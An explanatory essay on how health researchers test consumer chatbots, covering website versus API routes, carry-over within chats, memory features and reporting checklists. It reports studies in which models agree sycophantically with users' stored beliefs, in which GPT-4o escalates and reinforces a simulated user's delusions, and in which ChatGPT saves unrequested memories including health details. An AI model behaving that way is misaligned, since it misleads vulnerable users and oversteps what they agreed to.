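Liang and colleagues asked each of five products 46 questions on June 2 and 3, 2026. Before starting, they selected a model label by hand on each website, such as "ChatGPT-5.5 Instant" or "Gemini 3.5 Flash". They call the products "interfaces" because a label on a consumer website is not proof of which model version is answering. They also could not check the routing rules, the hidden instructions or the settings that control randomness.

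Other health researchers make the same distinction. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, a study of advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, compares chatbot products in their recorded configuration "rather than the underlying base model alone". The vascular study, *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, limits its findings to a defined period of access.

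Whether a paper says it tested a site or a model affects what a reader may conclude. Liang and colleagues found that the DeepSeek site generally gave easier text than the Gemini site. This is useful to someone who was choosing between the two sites that week, but a company that plans to call one of the models through an API can't assume that the difference will hold there.

Their protocol also covers usage limits, which the bacterial vaginosis log left out. If a quota warning or a notice of a model switch appeared, the investigators were to pause until the selected option was available again and exclude any reply that followed an automatic downgrade. No such notice appeared while they collected the 230 replies, but the product could have switched models without announcing it.

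Liang and colleagues left web search at its default, so a product could search for some questions and not others. Miao and colleagues turned off optional browsing. Either choice is defensible if the report states it, because the default is closer to what an ordinary user gets and turning search off removes one source of variation between products.

Zuo and colleagues recorded the displayed mode as well as the name. They tested ChatGPT in its default mode, Copilot in "Think deeper" mode, and DeepSeek and Doubao in "expert" mode, each on a different day between June 23 and 30, 2026. Differences between the products' results could therefore come partly from the mode or the date.

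### One reply per prompt in the orthodontic study

Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan sent 40 messages in Turkish to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini over four hours on the afternoon of May 20, 2026. They used a new chat for each message and archived only the first reply. The short window gave providers less time to update a product midway than a test spread over a week would have. Identifying the model was still a problem, since Copilot showed only the name "Smart mode" and did not disclose the underlying model.

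Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan kept a single reply to represent the first answer a patient might encounter. This is reasonable, since a patient doesn't generate five answers and take the most common one. But two patients who send the same message can get different answers, and one archived reply can't show how often this happens. They acknowledge this and note that their confidence intervals leave out variation between runs.

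Three orthodontists had chosen a treatment direction for each of 40 cases, and the study counted how often each chatbot agreed with the majority. ChatGPT agreed in 33 cases, Claude in 27, Copilot in 17 and Gemini in 15. Repeated runs would probably change some of these counts, but chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 18-case gap between ChatGPT and Gemini on its own.

The answer key was a larger source of doubt, and clean sessions could not reduce it. The three experts disagreed on 23 of the 40 cases. When Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan used the dissenting expert's answer in those cases, ChatGPT's agreement fell from 82.5% to 57.5%, Copilot's rose from 42.5% to 52.5%, and the overall difference between the four products was no longer statistically significant.

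Some researchers repeat their tests on several dates. *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots* tested five user-facing systems with questions about root canal treatment and related dental topics on July 9, 16 and 23, 2025. Repeating a test can reveal changes over time, but a difference between two dates may reflect either an update to the system or ordinary variation in its answers.

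### Gemini by API and ChatGPT by website

Burns and colleagues took 100 questions from a telehealth site where physicians had already answered them. On May 18 and 19, 2025, they put the same questions to Gemini 2.0 Flash and to ChatGPT running GPT-4o. They asked each question in a fresh session, with memory off so that no earlier question or reply could affect a later one.

The researchers used a Python script to send the questions to Gemini's API. ChatGPT had no free API access, so they pasted the questions into its website by hand, and usage limits stretched the work over two days. They chose these methods for cost and convenience, but any difference between the two chatbots' results could also come from using an API for one and a website for the other.

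Gemini's replies averaged 889.1 words and ChatGPT's 476.5. If *G* stands for Gemini's average length, *C* for ChatGPT's, and the subscript for the route, the gap is

*G*<sub>API</sub> − *C*<sub>web</sub> = (*G*<sub>API</sub> − *G*<sub>web</sub>) + (*G*<sub>web</sub> − *C*<sub>web</sub>)

The left side is about 413 words. The first bracket is the effect of the route on Gemini, and the second is the difference a person using both websites would see. Burns and colleagues did not measure *G*<sub>web</sub>, so we can't tell from their data how much each bracket contributes.

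The effect of using a website rather than an API may not be small. Lipphardt and colleagues tested newer models and found that Gemini's replies were shorter on the website than through the API, while ChatGPT's were longer. If the older models behaved the same way, the gap in reply length would be smaller in a test that used both websites and larger in one that used both APIs. The route may also have affected how often disclaimers such as "I am not a doctor" appeared, which was in 58% of Gemini's replies and 10% of ChatGPT's.

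The length comparison with physicians is more reliable, because physicians averaged 193.5 words, less than half the length of either chatbot's replies. For the comparison between chatbots, the researchers could have pasted the 100 questions into Gemini's website, as they did with ChatGPT.

Search can get mixed up with the product in the same way. Qin and colleagues tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek with web browsing off or unavailable, but tested Perplexity and Copilot with their default online search. Reviewers found hallucinations, which the study defines as clinically meaningful statements that are unsupported, misleading or contrary to guidelines, in the following shares of 108 replies:

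| Product | Web search | Replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Off or unavailable | 5.6% |
| ChatGPT | Off or unavailable | 7.4% |
| Copilot | On by default | 9.3% |
| Perplexity | On by default | 14.8% |

The two products with search did worse, but the study can't show whether search was the cause. Search is a plausible cause because Encarnación and colleagues found that turning it on lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.3 Instant. Qin and colleagues closely controlled the computer, network, internet address and browser versions, all of which probably affect a reply less than whether the product can search the web.

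### A new account, then batches of five

Alonso Sousa and colleagues created a new account for each of nine chatbots so that no earlier conversation could affect the evaluation. They then entered 250 exam questions in batches of five to avoid overloading the chatbot or losing context.

A new account prevents exchanges before the test from affecting the answers, but earlier exchanges within the test may still affect them. Each account had received 245 questions before the last batch. It is unclear from the methods section whether each batch had its own chat. Even if it did, batching partly defeats the purpose of a new account, because the model received five questions at once and its answer to the fifth could depend on the other four.

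The team used paid subscriptions for OpenAI and xAI products and free access for the rest. The two highest scores, 90.8% for ChatGPT 4.5 and 90.4% for ChatGPT o1 Pro, came from paid products, so the results compare subscription plans as well as companies.

### Text in the context is not training

Koçak and colleagues had the most elaborate procedure of the eight teams for isolating questions from one another. In April 2024, they entered each exam question in a new private browser session, connected through a VPN (which routes internet traffic through another computer to hide the user's address), and waited briefly between questions. In ChatGPT and Gemini, they also cleared the conversation history after each question. They say they reset the session to stop the models from "learning or adapting based on previous interactions".

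The reset was sensible, but if "learning" means training, it is the wrong word for what the reset prevents. In the notation *f*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *p*) introduced earlier, training changes the weights θ, while an earlier question in the same chat changes only the prompt *p*. Opening a new chat removes that question from the prompt.

Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*, warn against this confusion in medical research. They reserve "training" and "fine-tuning" for procedures that modify a model's parameters, and separate these from prompts and retrieved documents, which affect only the particular setup. The confusion arises partly because researchers also use "in-context learning" to describe a model picking up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Koçak and colleagues may have been thinking of something similar.

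Text in the context can have a large effect without any training. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. They varied only what else was in the prompt. The model saw a single outcome, saw a single outcome along with its own earlier ratings, or rated all the outcomes together.

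They described the size of a rating with a power law, in simplified form

*r* = β*x*<sup>ρ</sup>

where *x* is the amount of money, β sets the scale and ρ determines how strongly the rating responds to the amount. If ρ is 1, doubling the money doubles the rating. The table gives the range of ρ for the two models tested in all three conditions, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5.

| What the prompt contained | ρ | Increase in rating when the amount doubles |
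|---|---|---|
| One outcome | about 0.16 to 0.20 | 12% to 15% |
| One outcome and the model's earlier ratings | about 0.34 to 0.56 | 27% to 47% |
| All outcomes together | about 0.87 to 0.98 | 83% to 97% |

The experiment shows that the same model can give quite different answers when its earlier answers are in its context. However, it did not test a chat website, and ratings of feelings are probably easier to shift than answers to a medical exam.

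Earlier questions influence a chatbot's answers through the text of the chat, so an evaluator can remove that influence by starting a new chat, provided that no memory feature reintroduces it. If the chatbot instead learned from each question by changing its weights, a new chat would not help, because it would use the same changed weights. Other people's questions would also affect the test, since many users share the same model.

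The time gaps did little to prevent carry-over, because earlier messages are still in the chat after a minute. The private window would not have kept out account memory if the researchers signed in to the same account each time. Koçak and colleagues write that the VPN prevented the models from linking sessions by keeping the internet address consistent, but a constant address would, if anything, make it easier for a website to recognize the same visitor.

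Only some of the four websites they used were ordinary chat products. They reached Gemini 1.5 Pro through Google AI Studio and Command R+ through Cohere's playground, both developer tools. So a protocol described as using "web interfaces" may not have covered the products the public uses.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Two sets of guidelines cover what medical researchers should disclose about chatbot tests. In *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, the CHART Collaborative (2025) reviewed 137 earlier studies and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date or the number of chat sessions or prompts. The collaborative surveyed 531 people, including clinicians, researchers and journal editors, and held three expert panel meetings. It then published the CHART checklist, which has 12 items divided into 39 parts.

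The other set, MI-CLEAR-LLM, is shorter and focuses on how researchers select and use the model. The original version, *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2024), was mainly for studies of chat websites. The 2025 update also covers APIs and models that researchers run themselves.

| Detail | CHART (2025) | MI-CLEAR-LLM (2024) | MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) |
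|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Place | City and country | No | No |
| Website or API | Yes | No | Yes, with the reason |
| Separate chat for each question | Yes | Yes | No; asks only whether questions went in together or in sequence |
| Memory between chats | No | No | When known |
| Subscription | Only in the accompanying diagram | No | No |
| Login status and account reuse | No | No | No |
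| Browser and private window | No | No | No |
| Usage limits and fallback models | No | No | No |

An evaluator could comply with CHART without accounting for carry-over between chats. The checklist includes an item on whether the prompts were entered in separate chat sessions. Someone who opened a new chat for each question in one account, with memory on, could truthfully answer yes. Miao and colleagues structured their report around CHART but still listed details missing from their log.

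The 2025 version of MI-CLEAR-LLM improves on the original by mentioning memory between sessions, but evaluators are expected to report it only "when known". That qualification makes sense for hidden instructions, which a provider may not publish, but it is too lenient for memory settings that the evaluator can open and read. The update is also less clear than the original about separate chats. For chat websites, evaluators are to report whether they entered the questions all at once or one after another in a dialogue, and neither option describes a new chat for each question.

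Park and colleagues also advise against using chat websites for standalone medical questions, because earlier messages in a chat affect later answers. They recommend separate API calls instead, which is good advice for a study of the model. In a study of what patients see, testers can stay in the app and remove this influence by starting a new chat for each question, but they still need to deal with account memory.

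The 2025 update reprints a passage from a radiology study as an example of how to report access modes. The study used chat websites for OpenAI's models and APIs for those from Google and Meta. The passage describes this clearly, but disclosure doesn't make the comparison fair. It has the same flaw as the comparison between Gemini and ChatGPT in the study of emotional content.

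## Earlier messages in the same chat

Most published protocols open a new chat for each question, which changes the text that the model receives. Suppose an evaluator asks questions *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on in one chat and gets replies *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. In the notation introduced earlier, the reply to question *t* is a sample from

*f*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *s*, *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

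where *s* stands for the hidden instructions and anything else the product adds. In a new chat, the reply to the same question is a sample from

*f*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *s*, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Only the input differs, since the weights θ are the same in both cases.

### What spreads from one answer to the next

A language model continues text, so a pattern earlier in a chat can make similar text more likely later. A model that has just diagnosed eczema several times may diagnose it again. If it has called a drug safe, it may still call it safe when a later question gives reason for doubt. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models rely too heavily on their own past replies, so errors, invented facts and habits of style spread to later turns.

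Evaluators sometimes use this effect on purpose. Wang and colleagues put 25 worked examples before each science question from ARC.

The format of answers can also change over a long chat, and this can look like a loss of knowledge. Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, gave six models 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. They placed up to about 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation before each question, using either real users' chats on other topics or quiz questions and answers from fields such as history and law. In the quiz condition, the instructions on how to answer appeared either only at the start or both at the start and just before the science question.

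| Model | No earlier text | After unrelated chats | After a quiz, instructions only at the start | After a quiz, instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5% | 35.2% | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2% | 38.4% | 19.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 42.1% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 48.1% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 45.8% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1% | 39.2% | 20.5% | 41.6% |

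In the longest context, Gemini Flash scored 12.8%, about half of what random guessing would score, and dropped from third to last in the ranking, while Claude Haiku rose from last to third. Forgetting the science can't be the whole explanation for a score below chance. Hankache and colleagues found that the main problem was formatting. Models often chose the right option but wrote it in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Repeating the instructions recovered most of the loss, so an evaluator who has to stay in one chat can reduce the problem by restating the answer format with every question.

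That wouldn't remove the whole effect, because GPT-4o lost almost seven points after unrelated chats even though the instructions came right before the question. It had already lost that much with 4,000 tokens of context, or roughly 3,000 words, which three or four long chatbot replies could fill. These models are now several generations old. Hankache and colleagues also supplied the earlier answers themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model copies its own earlier answers.

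### An example with two diagnoses

Suppose a model has to tell apart two skin conditions that are equally common. In a new chat it is right 80% of the time for either condition. In a continuing chat, it repeats its previous answer with probability 0.2 and otherwise judges the case afresh. If the cases come in random order, the previous answer fits the current case half the time, and expected accuracy after the first case is

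0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

The model has lost six points without getting any worse at recognizing either condition.

Now suppose the evaluator shows all the cases of one condition in a row. The previous answer is then right as often as the model is, so accuracy *a* satisfies

*a* = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2*a*

which gives *a* = 0.8. The average is the same as with new chats, but the errors cluster. After a wrong answer, the chance of another is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%, and after a right answer it is 16%. One hundred answers of this kind carry about as much information as 67 independent ones, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. The copying also shows up when the evaluator moves on to the other condition, since expected accuracy on the first case of the new block is only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

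The order of the cases therefore determines whether copying lowers the score or changes only the pattern of errors. An evaluator who looks only at average accuracy would miss the copying in the block.

### A reset after every five skin lesions

In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude in clinical and dermoscopic image analysis*, Boostani, Zouboulis and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how long a chat can get before this becomes a problem. They asked ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 for the most likely diagnosis of 772 images. About half showed basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, and the rest showed conditions that resemble it.

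Before the main test, the team ran a pilot using both series of lesions with the same diagnosis and mixed series. Gemini tended to repeat the preceding diagnosis after about 10 to 12 cases of the same kind. ChatGPT and Claude did not obviously do this in series of up to 12. The team then started a new chat after every five lesions in all three products, a limit they considered conservative but still manageable.

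Five is a safe number if echoing begins only after a long series, but the pilot is weak evidence for that. Boostani and colleagues don't report how many series they ran or how many answers repeated. In a series of identical cases, correct answers look the same as echoed ones, so echoing is visible only when the model repeats a mistake or the correct diagnosis changes. Echoing is easier to detect in a mixed series, but still easy to miss if it's infrequent. A model that copied one answer in five would copy only about two in a series of 12, and some of those would be right by chance.

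If copying starts with the second case, as in the two-diagnosis example, a reset after every five cases recovers little of the lost accuracy. With cases in random order, expected accuracy is 80% on the first case in each set of five and 74% on the other four. The average is 75.2%, which recovers 1.2 of the six lost points.

Boostani and colleagues acknowledge that a new chat for each image would have been the most conservative choice, and that they can't fully exclude subtle carry-over within a group of five. Separate chats would also have been the better choice. They would have needed 772 chats per product instead of between 108 and 155, but opening a chat adds little work to submitting an image, which they had to do anyway.

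Carry-over is unlikely to have changed their main conclusion that none of the three products is fit for diagnosing this cancer. On ordinary clinical photographs, ChatGPT was right in 75.0% of cases, Claude in 64.3% and Gemini in 50.7%. When photographs are in random order, copying earlier answers pulls accuracy toward 50%, so it could hide some skill, but not much in Gemini's case. Under the assumptions of the two-diagnosis example, even if Gemini had copied half of its answers after the first in each group, its accuracy in new chats would have been only about 51%.

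### No visible effect on BBQ

Wang and colleagues reran the stereotype benchmark BBQ with a new chat for each question, and scores barely differed from those in the main interface runs (*p* = 0.57 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.97 for GPT-5.3 Instant).

What this shows depends on how the main runs were done. The methods section describes fresh chats throughout, but the appendix describes one session with the history present.

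The similarity between the two sets of scores is evidence against carry-over only if the appendix is right that the last question followed 199 others in the same chat. If the methods section is right, both sets came from fresh chats, and comparing them can't reveal carry-over.

Even then, the check could detect only fairly large effects and could have missed a loss of two points. If the replies are independent, the 95% confidence interval for Haiku's difference runs from about 3 points worse with history to 5 points better. This rules out frequent copying, because a model that repeated its previous letter one time in five would lose about 10 points if the right answers are evenly spread over BBQ's three lettered options.

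The result also applies to short, self-contained multiple-choice questions. It gives little reassurance about a series of similar images, where the answer to one case is also plausible for the next.

### When one task runs over several messages

Carry-over can be much larger when the messages belong to the same task. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared giving a model a complete task with revealing it piece by piece. In one arithmetic problem, the model has to work out when a boy will have 60 snowballs if he makes them at a certain rate and some melt. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, then supplies the numbers over several messages.

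Laban and Hayashi simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Splitting a task across several messages lowered scores by an average of 39% compared with giving the original task in one message. When they put the same pieces into a single message, models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then build on the wrong answer.

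Results also became less predictable. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores on the same task more than doubled, while the 90th percentile score fell by only 16%. A model that answers complete questions consistently in fresh chats may therefore be inconsistent in a long conversation.

The 39% figure is a poor estimate of what happens when an evaluator asks unrelated questions in one chat. Separate exam questions are less like the snowball problem than like a translation task that Laban and Hayashi also split across messages. In that task, each message added two sentences, which the model could translate without reconsidering the rest. On a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, GPT-4o scored 35.9 when given the whole document and 40.9 when given the pieces, and GPT-4o mini scored 41.7 and 42.1.

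Newer models still do worse when a task is split across several messages. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a drop of 13.7 points on a 100-point scale for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of models that look up documents before answering, found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

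Li and colleagues also tested whether the model's own replies contribute to the problem. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. Among tasks with a pass or fail result, 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) became successes, while 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) became failures.

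Some of these changes are due to chance, because a second attempt at a failed task can succeed without any edit. To check this, the team also regenerated the final answer with the history intact in 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B. Answers generated from the edited history still scored about 36 points higher. The model had done worse in these conversations than with the complete task, so the figure doesn't describe a typical chat, but it does show that the model's earlier replies lowered its scores.

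Earlier replies can also help. Removing them lowered scores by 13.3 points on programming tasks, perhaps because the model no longer had its earlier drafts, but raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks where the model had to call software functions.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the task had hurt performance. Changing a single reply improved the result in 63.7% of them. The reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference (a correlation of −0.005). The two-diagnosis example, in which only the previous answer counts, is therefore too simple for some tasks. An evaluator also can't count on a few unrelated questions between test items to remove the influence of earlier items.

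### When the conversation is what the evaluator wants to measure

Starting a new chat for every message would invalidate some tests. According to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, 36.4% of turns in real conversations are largely self-contained. Many of the others depend on earlier messages. For example, a patient might ask whether the advice just given also applies during pregnancy.

A model may score lower later in a conversation because of the earlier messages or because the later questions are harder. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of real patients' questions and follow-ups, every model scored lower after the first turn, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100. The follow-ups are different questions from the first ones, so these drops don't show which explanation is right. An evaluator could test this by asking the same follow-up in a new chat, along with the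 background needed to understand it.

Kirgis and colleagues kept the history within each 20-turn conversation because they wanted to know how ChatGPT behaves as a user becomes more deluded. GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT referred the user to outside help about equally, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.85 per turn. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and rose until near the end, when a user whose delusions have grown may need help most. An evaluator who started a new chat every five turns would have seen GPT-4o's peak but missed most of GPT-5's increase.

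The two models were also close on escalation and delusion reinforcement in the first few turns, but diverged sharply in the second half. Over the full 20 turns, GPT-4o averaged 3.57 per turn for reinforcing delusions and GPT-5 averaged 1.06. Testing single messages would have shown little of this difference. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o spent the first five turns calming the user and recommended professional help, then escalated rapidly after about turn 7.

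The simulated user reacted to each reply, so a late turn depends on all the turns before it. The results don't show how either model would have responded to the same late message in a new chat.

Turns within a conversation depend on one another, so the team calculated the standard error from whole conversations:

SE = *s* / √*C*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the conversations' average scores and *C* is the number of conversations, 14 for each combination of model and route. Each combination had 280 turns, but using 280 instead of 14 would make the standard error about 4.5 times smaller without adding any independent conversations.

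## Memory that carries over from other chats

A new chat starts without the messages from earlier chats, but the product may add some of their content back to the context. For example, if an evaluator tells ChatGPT on Monday that she is writing about asthma, ChatGPT may mention asthma in a new chat on Thursday. The mention must come from text that the product stored.

### How old information gets into a new chat

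The product first extracts information from a chat. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced how ChatGPT does this. During a conversation, the model can send a short text to an internal tool called "bio", which adds, changes or deletes an entry in the account's memory.

Claude now also saves memories while the user is chatting. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* (as of November 23, 2026), if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can take this into account. An older version, which a few organizations still have, updates a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. An evaluator using the older version could ask all the questions in one afternoon before the first one reached memory, but in the current version the first question can affect the answer to the second.

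The product stores the extracted text with the account, separately from the chat, so deleting the chat may leave the memory in place. The simplest way to use the memories is to put all of them before the new question, written [*M* ∥ *q*] in the notation introduced earlier. Many products do this, according to Pulipaka and colleagues. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, but OpenAI says it looks for relevant context only when this is likely to improve a response.

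One way to select memories is by similarity. A program turns each memory *m* and the question *q* into lists of numbers, *e*(*m*) and *e*(*q*), that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The product keeps a memory only if

*e*(*m*) · *e*(*q*) / (‖*e*(*m*)‖ ‖*e*(*q*)‖) > τ

The left side is the cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1, and the developer chooses the threshold τ. The prompt becomes [*M*<sub>*q*</sub> ∥ *q*], where *M*<sub>*q*</sub> is the memories that pass the threshold.

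A relevance threshold can keep a user's taste in music out of an answer about taxes. It helps much less when an evaluator's questions all concern one subject, because a memory from the first question about shingles is likely to pass the threshold for the next 45.

### What the product can draw on

Saved memories are the easiest to inspect, because the user can open a list of them. But ChatGPT now has two memory systems. The older one keeps individual items, while "improved memory" continually updates a broader summary. Some users can switch between them. An evaluator who reports an empty list of saved memories should therefore report which system the account used.

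Chat-history recall has no such list. What ChatGPT remembers from past chats can change as it updates what seems useful. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit for this feature. When it is on, ChatGPT may also use the name on the account, even if the user never typed it in a chat.

Gemini's version of custom instructions is called "Instructions for Gemini", and Claude has personal preferences and custom styles. Testers can easily forget these settings. An instruction saved months ago to keep answers short can still shorten every reply in a test, whatever the topic.

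Some products also have projects, which group related chats. ChatGPT offers project-only memory, which stops chats inside a project and chats outside it from referring to each other. On August 31, 2026, Anthropic still described each Claude project's memory as separate from other projects and from ordinary chats. By November 23, Claude could use a project's memory in chats outside the project, and the account's general memory inside it, unless the user turned off "Use account memory" on the project's page. An evaluator who had used a separate Claude project to isolate each experiment would have to turn that setting off in each project.

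The last source is files and connected apps. ChatGPT and Gemini can both draw on Gmail. Gemini can also draw on Photos, YouTube and Google's search services, but its app connections are off by default, according to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. Files in ChatGPT's Library may be the most awkward for an evaluator. If the Library contains a spreadsheet of test questions and correct answers, ChatGPT could draw on it when answering those questions.

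### Memories that users had not asked for

Dash and colleagues studied data from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their records under the EU's data protection law and donated them for research. Each user had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The records of 65 users contained a total of 2,050 memory entries.

ChatGPT had created most of these memories without a detectable request from the user. The researchers searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that", "store" and "save", and found one in only 84 cases (4%). They attribute the other 96% to ChatGPT.

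A keyword search counts requests only roughly. It could miss "keep this in mind", and it could wrongly count a question about a grocery store as a request to store something. But even if it found only one in five requests, users would have asked for about 20% of the entries, which would not change the finding.

The 2,050 entries came from 1,058 conversations with 22,971 user messages, so about one message in 11 led to a memory. At that rate, 60 test questions would leave five or six entries in the account. The actual number is probably lower, because the count excludes conversations that produced no memories.

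OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. The study nevertheless found health information in the memories of 35% of participants. It used GPT-4o to label the entries, and the model agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100, so the 35% figure is approximate.

The user's own words directly supported 84% of the memory entries. This is reassuring for ordinary users, but not for evaluators who write prompts as an invented patient, because a faithful memory of a prompt that begins "I have diabetes" is that the user has diabetes.

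A product can also attach a fact to the wrong person. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant that would suit a vegetarian colleague. The assistant stores that the user is vegetarian, and three weeks later it resists recommending a steakhouse for the user's birthday. The example is hypothetical, but the paper uses 1,079 candidate memories that real users judged. The users didn't want the assistant to store 28% of them. Confusion about whom a fact described was the reason in only 15 cases, while 108 involved false memories.

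### How memories change answers

Pulipaka and colleagues built the PersistBench benchmark to measure two ways memories can harm an answer. In cross-domain leakage, the model brings in a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored belief or trait leads the model to agree with the user when it should give a neutral, factual answer. For example, a model that has stored a user's belief that a diet cures arthritis might recommend the diet when the user asks only which treatments have good evidence.

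The benchmark has 500 samples, each with a question and four to 16 memories. There are 200 samples for each kind of failure and 100 in which the model needs a memory to answer well. This last group prevents a model from getting a perfect score by ignoring memory.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the samples and variations on them, and a search procedure favored versions that made three other models fail. The team then tested the best candidates on three more models, and human annotators checked every sample for realism. For the two kinds of harm, each of the 18 models in the main test answered every question three times. Another model graded the replies, and a sample counted as a failure if any of the three replies failed.

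| Model | Brought in an irrelevant memory | Memory-induced sycophancy | Failed to make full use of a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 83.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.5% | 99.0% | 4.0% |
| Median of all 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

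These percentages don't show how often memory spoils an answer in everyday use. The team searched for samples that cause failures, and counting the worst of three replies raises the rates further. Suppose *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance that a single reply to sample *i* fails. If the three replies are independent, the expected failure rate over *N* samples is

*F* = (1/*N*) Σ [1 − (1 − *f*<sub>*i*</sub>)³]

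For a model with *F* = 53%, the average chance that a single reply fails is between 22%, if all samples are equally difficult, and 53%, if the model always fails on some samples and never on the others. For sycophancy, a rate of 97.8% implies that between 72% and 97.8% of single replies fail, so the problem is severe on these samples even at the lower limit.

Two controls indicate that the memories caused much of this. When Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped memories between samples, cross-domain leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy, though some remained.

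In the benchmark, GPT-5.2 rarely brought in an irrelevant memory, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in most samples. If an evaluator left the same memories in both accounts, Gemini's results could suffer more, and the comparison would partly measure how each model handles those memories. However, the benchmark gave the models memories in a reconstructed system prompt and did not test the chat products themselves. The models are also several versions old.

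When the researchers selected memories by similarity and raised the threshold from 0 to 0.6, average cross-domain leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. When they instead had another model choose the memories, leakage fell to 31% and sycophancy barely changed. Sycophancy may have persisted because a user's belief about a subject is relevant to questions on that subject, so a filter for relevance lets it through.

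In a later experiment, *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped the memories under headings such as health, employment and finance instead of giving the model one long list. Across seven models, their best arrangement reduced cross-domain leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points, but sycophancy was still about 95%, compared with 96.5% for the plain list. The experiment used the same samples as the earlier paper, and the two papers share an author, so it doesn't independently confirm the high sycophancy rates. It does suggest that organizing the memories better won't solve the problem.

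### What "off" means in three products

"Memory off" in a protocol could mean that the product didn't read old memories, didn't write new ones, or both. Blocking reading in every chat is enough to prevent carry-over within a series of tests. If an evaluator blocks only writing, the product can still use any older memories.

The settings also differ between products and have changed during 2026. The table describes ChatGPT in late October, Claude in late November and Gemini between March and August.

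| Setting | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory by default | Varies by plan, region and workspace | On for Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans | On where Google has introduced it in the UK |
| Memory off for the account | Stops personalization from memory, but may use these chats if the user turns memory on again | "Pause" stops reading and writing; searching past chats has a separate switch | Stops personalization from past chats |
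| Personalization off for one chat | "Unpersonalized" temporary chat stops reading and writing | "Memory" switch stops reading and writing; other chats can still find the chat by searching | Turning off Personal Intelligence stops reading but not writing |
| What a temporary chat can still use | Memories, custom instructions and plugins, unless "Unpersonalized" | Personal preferences and custom styles | No personalization |
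| Whether a temporary chat creates memories | No, unless the user saves the chat | No | No |

Claude does not later add chats that took place while memory was off to its memory, but ChatGPT may create memories from any that are still in the history when the user turns memory back on. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 questions in ChatGPT on Friday with memory off, then turns it on over the weekend for personal use. Turning memory off again before Monday's session would block the new memories, but if the evaluator forgets, Friday's questions could affect Monday's answers.

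Even with ChatGPT's memory turned off, or in an unpersonalized temporary chat, OpenAI may still use limited safety-relevant context from past conversations in rare, high-risk situations. This is unlikely to affect a test on arithmetic, but it could affect one that uses a single account to simulate a series of suicidal users, because the product might treat them as one person with a history of crises. Using a separate account for each simulated user would be a better precaution than turning memory off.

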